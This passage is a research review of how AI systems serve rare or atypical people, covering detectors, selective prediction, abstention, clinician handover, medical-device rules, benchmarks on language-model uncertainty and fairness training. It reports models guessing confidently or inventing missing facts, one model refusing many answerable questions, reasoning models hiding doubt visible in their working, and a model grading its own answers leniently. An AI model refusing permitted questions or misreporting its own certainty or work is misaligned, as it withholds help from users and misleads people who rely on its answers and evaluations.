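The hamster result suggests that training the skin detector on known rare rashes may not help it detect a rare disease that looks like acne, though the training should help with other rare rashes that look like the known ones.

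Balachandran (2026) argues in *Decodable but Not Detectable* that some apparent failures come from flawed tests. One detector scored an AUC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the AUC rose to 0.911.

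Even so, Balachandran's corrected tests support much of the original argument. Across 19 of these tests, a simple classifier given labelled examples of the foreign cases separated them from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors without such examples did worse. The model's responses contained the information needed to separate the cases, but these detectors could not identify which part of it was relevant.

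A doctor treating a woman of 108 needs to know whether the model is likely to be wrong about her. Asking whether her case comes from a different distribution is slightly the wrong question, because she and others in the tail belong to the same population as everyone else. The critique shows that no detector fitted only to common cases can be relied on to catch rare ones. Detectors can still be useful, since even a mediocre warning is worth having when a follow-up test is cheap.

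### Ordinary-looking failures and strange-looking successes

A detector can miss a case where the model's usual rule fails because the person looks ordinary. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that looks for fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Like the collapsed-lung model, it can learn to rely on the chest tube that doctors use in treatment. An untreated patient's X-ray has no tube, like those of most healthy people, so the model may confidently miss the fluid, and a detector is unlikely to flag the case.

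A detector can also flag people whom the model handles well. A detector that used age would flag every centenarian in intensive care, even though one standard risk score ranked their risk of death well. Flagging these people can delay their care for no benefit.

A detector could flag every rare person and still be poor at identifying which of the model's answers need checking. Testers should check whether the model makes more errors on flagged cases than on the rest, as well as whether the flagged cases are unusual.

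### Selective prediction and the gap between groups

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a cut-off. Raising the cut-off usually makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more people without one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes novelty rejection, for cases outside the training distribution, from ambiguity rejection, for cases close to the boundary between two answers. A confidence cut-off is better at catching ambiguous cases than novel ones, so a rare person whose case looks clear will still get an answer.

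Abstaining can make results worse for outliers, even though it seems a natural way to protect them. Suppose a model answers only when it is confident, and its cases are 100 people from a common group and 100 from a rare one.

| | Common group | Rare group |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 80 | 15 |
| Right but not confident | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong and not confident | 8 | 20 |
| Wrong but confident | 2 | 40 |
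| Accuracy if the model answers everyone | 90% | 40% |
| Accuracy if it answers only when confident | 98% | 27% |

Abstaining removes most of the errors in the common group. In the rare group, it removes more right answers than wrong ones, because the model tends to be most confident when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues analysed this using each case's margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, abstaining raises accuracy when the model gets more than half the group's cases right and lowers it when the model gets fewer than half right.

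They tested the idea on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell on a task about hair colour, and on three others, including the chest X-rays, it rose at some cut-offs and fell at others. On the fifth task, classifying how pairs of sentences were related, accuracy rose for every group but the gap between groups widened. When the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

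When the researchers instead used models trained to be similarly accurate for every group, abstaining helped all of them. That training requires group labels, which are often missing for rare traits. The experiments show that abstaining can harm a group, but not how often it harms people with rare traits, because the datasets had large groups and known misleading cues.

### How an average refusal rate hides rare people

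Suppose a clinic uses a model on 1,000 people, 990 with common conditions and 10 with a rare one. The model gives no answer for 99 of the common cases and 6 of the rare ones. That is only 10.5% of people overall, but it is 60% of those with the rare condition, compared with 10% of those with common ones.

A high refusal rate may be right for rare cases. If the model would have been wrong about five of the six it refused, refusing prevents five wrong answers and withholds one correct answer. The model still answers the other four, and a clinic that tracks only the overall rate won't notice if those answers are wrong. Only 6 of the 105 refused cases are rare, so the staff who receive them will mostly see common conditions and may come to expect a common condition each time.

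Uneven refusal also occurs in recent models. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that match images with text on pictures of land and water birds, some shown against the wrong background. With a confidence cut-off meant to let them answer 80% of images, the models answered images from the worst-affected group 13 to 22 percentage points less often than average. A different confidence score narrowed the gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On another dataset, the same change raised the worst-served group's error rate by 5 to 7 points and did not reliably narrow the gap in refusals.

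Sahoo and colleagues also compared each score with random noise. Mixing noise into a score spreads refusals more evenly across groups, because the noise is unrelated to group, but it also makes the model refuse more of its right answers. On the second dataset, one model's alternative score did no better than adding noise. A more even refusal rate therefore does not by itself show that a method serves rare people better.

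*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based refusal falls disproportionately on small subgroups. It proposes refusing only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers. This avoids penalising a group for being small, but a very small group will seldom provide that much evidence, so its members may get an answer that little data supports.

Refusals can also be spread fairly evenly across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. The refusal rate was about 20% overall, 19–22% for each recorded gender category, and close to 20% at different levels of ability. It rose with school year, from 15–18% for younger pupils to 22–29% for older ones. These groups are much larger than a tail subgroup, so the result can't show whether students with very uneven abilities were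 refused more often.

### Whether the person who receives the case knows more

Handing a case over helps if the recipient is more likely than the model to be right about it. A specialist in the patient's disease probably meets this standard, but a general doctor may not, because doctors working alone often miss rare diseases. A doctor can at least order a test to get information the model never had, whereas a loan officer has no test for whether an applicant will repay.

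Many evaluations of selective prediction assume that people who receive a case will decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can be due to pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Some saw all the AI's predictions. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them.

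On the conditions the AI got wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong prediction. Hiding the wrong prediction recovered part of the lost accuracy. But when clinicians knew the AI had abstained, they more often failed to give a treatment the patient needed, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. They may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this.

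The experiment was unusually favorable to abstention because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The system therefore withheld every wrong prediction and few correct ones. A real detector would let some wrong predictions through. The experiment also used common conditions, so the effect may differ in size for rare diseases.

The information given in a handover also matters. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, using data from wildlife conservation, that people did much better when they were told that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues favour showing the prediction with a yellow warning flag, mainly for legal reasons. Withholding uncertain predictions means that some people get a decision made with AI while others wait for a person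 to decide alone. If people from one protected group are in the second situation more often, this could be unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010.

Sargeant and colleagues think a flag is easier to justify in law because the decision-maker sees the prediction in every case, but they say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions. Wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy, which is a reason for caution, although those predictions carried no warning. For a patient with a suspected rare disease, a sensible compromise would be to show the doctor why the system flagged the case and suggest a test, but hide the predicted diagnosis until the doctor has formed an opinion. None of these studies tested that arrangement.

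### When human help has been cut

Handing a case over also requires someone to take it. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day and has 20 staff, who handle 50 each. It introduces an AI system that refuses to decide 10.5% of cases, and keeps three staff to handle them, enough for 150 cases a day at the old rate. But the refused cases are harder and take three times as long, so the three staff finish only 50 of the 105, and the queue grows by 55 people every day. If the refusal rates match those in the clinic example, someone with a rare situation is six times as likely as other applicants to end up in that queue.

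The same thing can happen with accessibility tools. If automatic captions work well in most meetings, an employer may stop paying for human captioners. A deaf employee in a fast technical discussion then has worse access than before. This loss does not show in average accuracy, so organisations should, before reducing staff, measure how long handed-over cases wait and how they turn out.

### A Parkinson's system with four actions

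*SGC-RML* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for assessing Parkinson's disease that separates several reasons for withholding an answer. The system first checks the quality of a recording, then whether the case is unlike the training data, then the model's uncertainty. The table shows the results for 419 people who wore smartwatches while doing movement tasks. The task was to classify each person as having Parkinson's, a similar disorder or neither.

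| Reason | Action | Share of people | Accuracy of the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor or incomplete recording | Ask for a new recording | 15.5% | 60.0% |
| Data unlike the training data | Refer to a clinician | 14.3% | 53.3% |
| High uncertainty | Withhold the answer | 8.4% | 68.6% |
| None of these | Give the answer | 61.8% | 77.2% |

The model was right about 70.4% of all the people and 77.2% of those who got an answer, so the checks found harder cases. They withheld answers from about 160 people, and the model was wrong about 65 of them. Choosing 160 people at random would have caught about 47 errors. About 59 people still got wrong answers, and the model was right about 53% of the people referred as unusual.

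Matching the action to the reason for flagging a case is a good idea, because a blurred recording needs to be redone and an unusual patient needs a specialist. But the cut-offs are fixed percentiles. The check for unusual data flags any case that scores above the 85th percentile of an earlier sample, so it would flag about 15% of similar people even if the model worked perfectly for all of them.

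The order of the checks could also keep someone whose tremor or other disability always produces a poor recording from ever reaching a clinician, because the system would ask for a new recording each time. Referring anyone whose second recording also fails would be a simple remedy. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their subgroup analysis is inadequate and that nobody has tested the system prospectively in a clinic. They did not measure whether clinicians were right about the people it referred.

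### Rules on a medical model's intended population

Software can detect some cases outside a model's scope with a simple rule instead of a statistical detector. If the data used to develop a model included no patients over 88, the software can check each patient's age and decline to answer for anyone older. This requires the developers to state who was in the data.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices. Most reached the market after the FDA found them "substantially equivalent" to an existing device in intended use, technology and performance. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that developers must train AI algorithms on data that reflects the population the device is intended for.

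The FDA's more detailed advice on AI devices, including how developers should address transparency and bias, has been in draft since January 2025. Finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even final FDA guidance is not legally binding.

Data that reflects the intended population can still include almost nobody like a particular patient, even though a label that says "adults" includes that patient in the model's scope. A more useful label would say how many people the model was tested on in each age band and with each relevant condition. A doctor could then see, for example, that a model for adults had been tested on only three centenarians.

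Developers can improve a device for a small group after approval. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a company can describe changes in advance, including better performance for a defined subpopulation. The company then needs no new submission for a change that follows the plan, meets the plan's criteria and stays within the device's intended use. Extending a model intended for adults so that it covers children would probably fall outside that use.

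These rules fit chatbots less well, because a chatbot can take questions about almost any condition from almost anyone. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it should assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

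## Whether language models recognise the limits of what they know

A chatbot takes questions from almost anyone, so an unusual person depends on it to warn them when its answer may not apply to them. This requires three separate abilities. Suppose a woman of 104 asks how much of a sleeping pill to take, without mentioning her age. If the model has learned little about the drug, it should say that it is unsure of the standard dose. It should also ask about things she left out that affect the dose, such as her other medicines. And although a reply written for a typical adult would suit most people who send that question, the model should allow for the possibility that she isn't typical.

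A model can have any of these abilities without the others. It could give the correct standard dose with well-calibrated confidence but never ask whether the person takes other medicines. It could also ask every question on a routine checklist and still miss the one fact that makes the person unusual.

### Facts that appear once in the training data

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation of why models state false facts with confidence. They begin with base models, which developers have trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots. The argument has three steps:

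1. Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A base model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can turn it into a true-or-false classifier by counting statements above a certain probability as true. The model's own error rate is at least about twice that classifier's.
2. Some facts follow no pattern. Nothing about a stranger's name reveals their birthday, so a model that never saw the date can't tell the right one from the 364 wrong ones.
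3. The facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicate how many are missing from it, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, about a fifth of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model.

A base model should then get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

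error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is 20% and there are 100 million examples, a well-calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18%. With 10,000 examples, the bound falls below zero, so it sets no minimum error rate for a small body of facts, such as those on a single rare disease.

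The errors fall mainly on facts the model never saw, and we can use the facts it saw once to estimate how common those are. Fewer errors fall on the once-seen facts themselves, because a model can memorise a fact from one example, as it should under Feldman's theory.

### What the bound assumes

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail. The bound also assumes that the facts are random, which is more restrictive. The name of the gene behind a disease is close to random, but the effect of kidney failure on a drug dose may follow from how the body removes the drug, so a model could work it out without having read it.

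The bound also requires the model to be roughly calibrated. Training on text prediction tends to produce calibration, because a model whose probabilities were consistently too high or too low could improve its score by rescaling them. A chatbot can avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no errors of this kind. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include the option of declining.

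The theory covers only doubt about facts. It excludes errors that depend on something the user left out, such as whether a question about phones meant mobiles or landlines. The unstated age of the woman asking about sleeping pills is the same kind of omission.

### Why tests can reward guessing

Chatbots could avoid many errors by declining to answer, but most tests don't reward this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

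They propose adding a confidence threshold, t, to each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

The argument shows that guessing is the best way to score well on these tests, but not that the tests caused any particular model to guess. There are other possible causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes guessing to preference training that rewards confident replies whether or not they are right.

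Some recent models guess much less. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that scores models on hard factual questions by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for refusing to answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.

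Claude Fable 5.1 reaches its score by knowing more of the answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it is worse at signalling when it does not know one. It is right on 68% of the questions, so its net score implies that it is wrong on about 22%. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it is right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. When Claude Fable 5.1 gives a full answer, it is wrong about a quarter of the time, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

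### Medical questions with no right answer

MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical exam questions, tests more than one of these abilities. Some questions have no right answer among the options, and others are impossible to answer. Earlier research using it concluded that language models lack the self-knowledge that medicine requires. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) repeated the test with two OpenAI models, asking each for an answer and a confidence level.

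| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| AUC for telling right answers from wrong by confidence | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Noticed that the right answer was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Noticed that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5's confidence is a fairly good guide to whether it is right, so the claim that models lack self-knowledge altogether is out of date. But the model did not detect nearly a third of the missing answers and more than 40% of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence was still high when it was wrong.

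The paper argues that these are separate abilities and that one can improve while another stays the same. Its evidence for this is limited, because the newer and more capable model did better on every measure. The results show only that the abilities have reached different levels in GPT-5.5.

### Questions that leave out a needed fact

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models avoid giving a definite answer when they should. It introduces the problem with a question about how much of a drug to give a dog. If the prescription is in milligrams per kilogram, the answer depends on the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, outdated information or missing facts. A model passed if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification.

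The 20 models almost always declined to answer one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never did so on MediQ, which withholds details of a patient's case. Larger models did no better overall than smaller ones. In a comparison of two reasoning models with the versions they came from, training for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but reduced how often the models declined to answer by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact, and they expressed more doubt in their working than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models' internal states indicate when a problem has no solution, but their answers don't report it.

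Instructions that described when to hold back helped both kinds of model, which suggests that part of the problem is a tendency that developers could change. However, the test used a small language model to judge whether each reply counted as holding back, and its judgments agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also old.

The MediQ result may look worse than it is. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that a mid-sized model gets 60–70% of MediQ cases right from the incomplete information alone. Guessing the most common condition works for most patients but tends to fail people in the tail, and a benchmark that counts only right answers would still reward guessing.

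HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, has a "context-seeking" theme that tests whether a model notices that key information is missing and asks for the most useful part of it (*Medmarks*, 2026). According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the best models' average HealthBench scores had doubled within a year, but context-seeking was still unreliable and worst-case scores were a third lower than average ones.

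### Final diagnoses and lists of alternatives

Early in a case, doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the evidence so far. To make a good list, they must recognise what they have not yet ruled out. An April 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* tested this skill in 21 language models on 29 published cases. The researchers revealed each case in stages, starting with the patient's age, sex and symptoms and ending with laboratory results.

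Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, reports in its summary *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that all the models gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but that each failed to produce an appropriate list of alternative diagnoses more than 80% of the time. HealthDay (2026) gives the same figure for the lists but says only that failure rates for final diagnoses were below 40%.

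The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds. Any response that was not fully correct counted as a failure (2 Minute Medicine, *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty*). A list with four of five expected conditions would fail, and a list has more chances to go wrong than a single diagnosis. Medical students graded the responses against a standard reference manual (Fierce Healthcare, *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*). The study tested models in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, which newer versions have since replaced.

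Each model received the next set of results even if its list was poor, so the study doesn't show that poor lists lead to wrong diagnoses. They could in a clinic, where a doctor who relies on a poor list may never order the test that would settle the diagnosis.

### Whether the failures persist in 2026 models

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and gave the rest to four recent models. Afrasyab counted a model as over-committing if it gave a confident, definite answer as though nothing were missing. In a separate test, Afrasyab removed the patient's details from 100 exam questions and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question".

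| Model | Accuracy on complete exam questions | Over-committed in conversation | Chose a diagnosis or treatment with the patient's details removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 8% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 30% | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 96% | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 33% | 15% |

All four models did well on the complete exam questions, so a lack of medical knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 over-committed least in conversation but most often on the exam questions, though the exam differences could be due to chance. A good result in one format may not carry over to another.

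The deletions were crude. In an audit of 33 shortened messages, Afrasyab found that 24 broke off mid-word, an obvious clue that something was missing, and that 14 were still answerable. When people leave things out, they usually give no such clue.

Explicit instructions don't solve the problem either. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models, none of them among the strongest available, on 171 questions from patients in the middle of a prescribed procedure. The researchers told the models not to assume anything about the patient's condition that they had not observed. Each model still made errors on more than a third of the questions on average. More background about the procedure settled some doubts but also led the models to make new unsupported assumptions about the patient.

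For the latest models, the clearest results come from a different field. *EarthRecord* (2026) asked questions about satellite images, including 12 that could not be answered from the images. GPT-6 Astra identified these as unanswerable in all 36 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 35 of 36, and an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, in only 5.

GPT-6 Astra also declined to answer 38.8% of the time on another set of questions that had answers, compared with 4.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. It declined 25 of those questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. A refusal can therefore reflect one model's caution more than a limit on the evidence.

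The best models of late 2026 can recognise missing evidence when the question concerns an image and "insufficient evidence" is an expected answer. The medical tests used slightly older models, which often failed to notice missing facts about a patient. Progress on satellite images is a reason to expect improvement in medicine, but it is weak evidence that models will notice missing facts when a patient's question looks complete.

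### Tests in which the model asks questions

Patients need models to ask for missing facts as well as to hold back. A question about her age would help the woman asking about sleeping pills more than a refusal would. In *PSEBench* (2026), models sorted reports of patient safety incidents and could ask for missing facts. On 1,362 reports with something missing, the best general-purpose models asked roughly one question per report. Three models specialised for medicine almost never asked, so medical training does not by itself teach a model to look for missing facts. One small general model asked four or more questions on most reports but rarely asked about the missing fact.

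In real cases, more than one fact is often missing. A drug may be safe for someone with weak kidneys and for someone on a certain heart medicine, but not for someone with both. Huang and colleagues built 5,251 problems that require a model to collect up to four missing facts, one question at a time. The medical problems come from decision trees in clinical guidelines, where one finding determines what to ask next.

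Models did worse as the number of missing facts grew. They usually recognised that something was missing but underestimated how much. On logic problems with two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They often stopped asking questions before they had enough information to determine the answer, and telling them how many facts were missing helped only slightly. On the medical problems, asking questions in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually collected every fact.

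The test is unusually informative about rare people because it includes every possible answer to each problem and weights them equally, so a model that always guesses the most common answer can't do well. But in most of the problems the models choose from a fixed list of facts, whereas a chatbot has to come up with its own questions. GPT-5 was among the strongest models in the main comparison, so newer models may do better.

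*AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested models in simulated consultations based on health records. Most often, the models failed to ask about the patient's medical history, and they tended not to follow up on unclear answers. These omissions would hurt someone with a rare condition in their history, or someone who finds it hard to describe symptoms. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a possible remedy. Its system uses a map of medical knowledge to find the fact that would best separate the remaining possibilities, then asks about it.

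### Advice for users with different circumstances

A question can look complete even when the usual answer would be wrong for the person asking. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested how giving a grader information about the person who asked for advice affects the grader's rating of its safety.

The researchers wrote 48 questions that anyone might ask about health and personal finance, based on themes in Reddit posts. They recruited people with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice to invent users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each user's profile listed 14 facts, such as income and debt. Highly vulnerable users had several risks at once, such as illness, isolation and little money. The researchers put the questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro without any information about the user.

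Another OpenAI model, o3, rated each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a profile provided.

| User's vulnerability | Rating without the profile | Rating with the profile, health | Rating with the profile, finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | about 5 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium | about 5 | about 4 | about 5 |
| High | about 5 | about 3 | about 3 |

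An answer that o3 rated "safe" for a generic user was "somewhat unsafe" for a highly vulnerable one. The pattern was similar for all three models. An evaluation based on an average user would miss this difference.

The models had no profile of the user, so they could not have tailored their answers. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which the user disclosed one, three or five facts. One version used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety. The other used the facts that ordinary chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention, based on a survey of 100 people per theme.

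Disclosure made little difference for users with low or medium vulnerability. For highly vulnerable users, it raised the rating from about 3 to almost 4, still short of "moderately safe". Kempermann and colleagues describe the effect as minimal, but for this group it removed roughly half of the two-point gap between ratings with and without the profile.

Whether professionals or users had chosen the facts made no significant difference, largely because their top five overlapped by an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance. This is encouraging for people whose risks come from familiar sources such as debt or chronic illness, but less so for people in the extreme tail. For them, the decisive fact may be a rare gene variant that was not among the 14 facts, and someone in psychosis or mania may not see their own state as relevant. What users in the survey said they would disclose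 may also differ from what they type.

Highly vulnerable users are not necessarily rare. The study also covered only single replies, so it doesn't show whether the models would have asked the right questions in a longer conversation.

### How far to trust a model as the judge

The ratings in *Safe for Whom?* all come from one language model, o3, and the researchers did not check them against experts. When told that a user is poor, ill and isolated, o3 might lower its rating for any advice, however suitable. The researchers could test this by asking o3 to rate advice that a professional had written for that user, which should score well. They could also pair answers with the wrong profiles to see whether the ratings depend on how well the advice suits the person or only on how vulnerable the person sounds.

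Kempermann and colleagues treat the similar pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable. But the same judge rated all six combinations, so a bias in the judge would produce the same consistency.

Afrasyab's results suggest how much the choice of judge can matter. When GPT-5.5 graded its own answers, it appeared to over-commit in 14% of conversations. When the three judges from other companies graded them, the figure was 30%. On a sample of 50 answers from all four models, the AI judges approved between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the answers that all four AI judges had approved.

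If o3 is lenient in the same way, the advice in *Safe for Whom?* was less safe than o3 rated it. But leniency alone would not create a gap between users, because it would affect ratings both with and without a profile. The finding that generic advice is riskier for vulnerable people is plausible on other grounds, but whether the gap is really two points is uncertain until experts rate the same answers.

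### What a confident answer tells the user

A confident answer is more likely to be right, but how much more likely depends on the model and the user. Suppose a model sounds confident in 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If it is right for 90% of ordinary users, a confident tone raises the chance that its answer is right from 90% to 92%. If it is right only half the time for people with a certain rare condition, the same tone raises that chance from 50% to 58%. The answer doesn't show users which group they are in.

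A model's numerical confidence rating is not necessarily a better guide to its accuracy than its tone. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) found that models' stated confidence clustered between 80 and 100, and that small models gave ratings in this range regardless of their accuracy. As an alternative, the study examined token probabilities, the chances a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, but chatbot users don't normally see these.

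Asking a model the same question in several separate chats can expose its uncertainty about a fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. Repetition is much less useful when the question omits a relevant detail. If a question about a drug dose doesn't mention the patient's kidney disease, a model may assume normal kidneys and give the same unsuitable dose every time, so agreement between its answers is little evidence that the assumption is correct.

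A user with an unusual body or history can state it and ask which other facts would change the answer. If the reply mentions kidney function, for example, the user can check it with a doctor. A reply that mentions no other facts doesn't show that nothing else matters, because the models in these tests often underestimated how much information was missing.

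## Training methods and personal baselines that serve rare people better

Users can fill some of a model's gaps by describing what is unusual about themselves. Developers can also make rare cases count for more in training, or have the model compare each person with their own past.

### Three training objectives

Suppose group g makes up a share p_g of the training data and the model's average loss on it is L_g. Developers can choose among three goals:

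- ordinary training: minimise Σ p_g L_g
- weighted training: minimise Σ w_g p_g L_g
- worst-group training: minimise the largest L_g

Setting each weight w_g to 1/p_g makes every group count equally, whatever its size. Researchers call the third goal group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high, so training focuses more on whichever group is doing worst.

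In the earlier drug example, ordinary training takes about 2,300 steps to get the carriers' dose right, compared with 21 for everyone else's. When both groups get equal weight, each takes 44 steps. Without the genetic test, weighted and worst-group training both predict 5 units for everyone, halfway between what the two groups need. This cuts the carriers' error from 9.9 units to 5 but raises everyone else's from 0.1 to 5.

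### Gains and costs in the original experiments

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compared the three goals on tasks where a shortcut works for most examples. For instance, water birds usually appear against water, and few of the blond people in a set of celebrity photographs are men.

| Task | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary | Weighted | Group DRO | Average accuracy: ordinary | Weighted | Group DRO |
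|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Blond or dark hair | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| How two sentences relate | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. Blond men make up only 0.85% of the training photographs, so in 100,000 photographs with the same mix, group DRO would correct about 350 errors on blond men and make about 2,350 new ones on other people. Making about seven new errors for each one corrected may be worthwhile if errors on the rare cases are deadly and the new errors lead only to a repeat test.

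These gains appeared only when the researchers stopped the models from fitting the training data perfectly, by ending training early or penalising large values of the models' adjustable numbers. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on the hair task was 41.1% under both ordinary training and group DRO. A model that has memorised every training example has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has no high-loss group to prioritise.

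These experiments don't necessarily contradict Feldman's argument that models need to memorise rare examples. Even the smallest group had 56 examples, and the model could learn to classify them by the bird instead of the background. When a group has one example and shares no such pattern with others, memorising it may be the best a model can do.

### Later comparisons

A much simpler method does nearly as well. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, discarded examples from the larger groups until every group was the same size as the smallest. Across four tasks, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8%, compared with 80.5% for group DRO and 73.5% for ordinary training. The method doesn't help in the extreme tail, because it would shrink a dataset of 100,000 people, ten of them rare, to 20 people.

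Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter most when developers choose which trained model to keep. Choosing a model without these labels lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

Group labels are of limited use when a group is tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mostly used datasets in which each minority group had eight examples for training and two for choosing the model. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy in eight of nine tests, but the gains ranged from one to 48 percentage points. On the hair-colour task, it classified only two more photographs correctly in one test and four more in another. Delzer and Bender call the choice of model unreliable when it rests on only two examples.

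The best method overall in their study creates altered copies of training images and asks an expert, or a model standing in for one, whether the right answer has changed. This adds new examples to the rare group instead of reusing the same eight. The method did not help on one of the two sets of tumour slides. Bender helped invent it.

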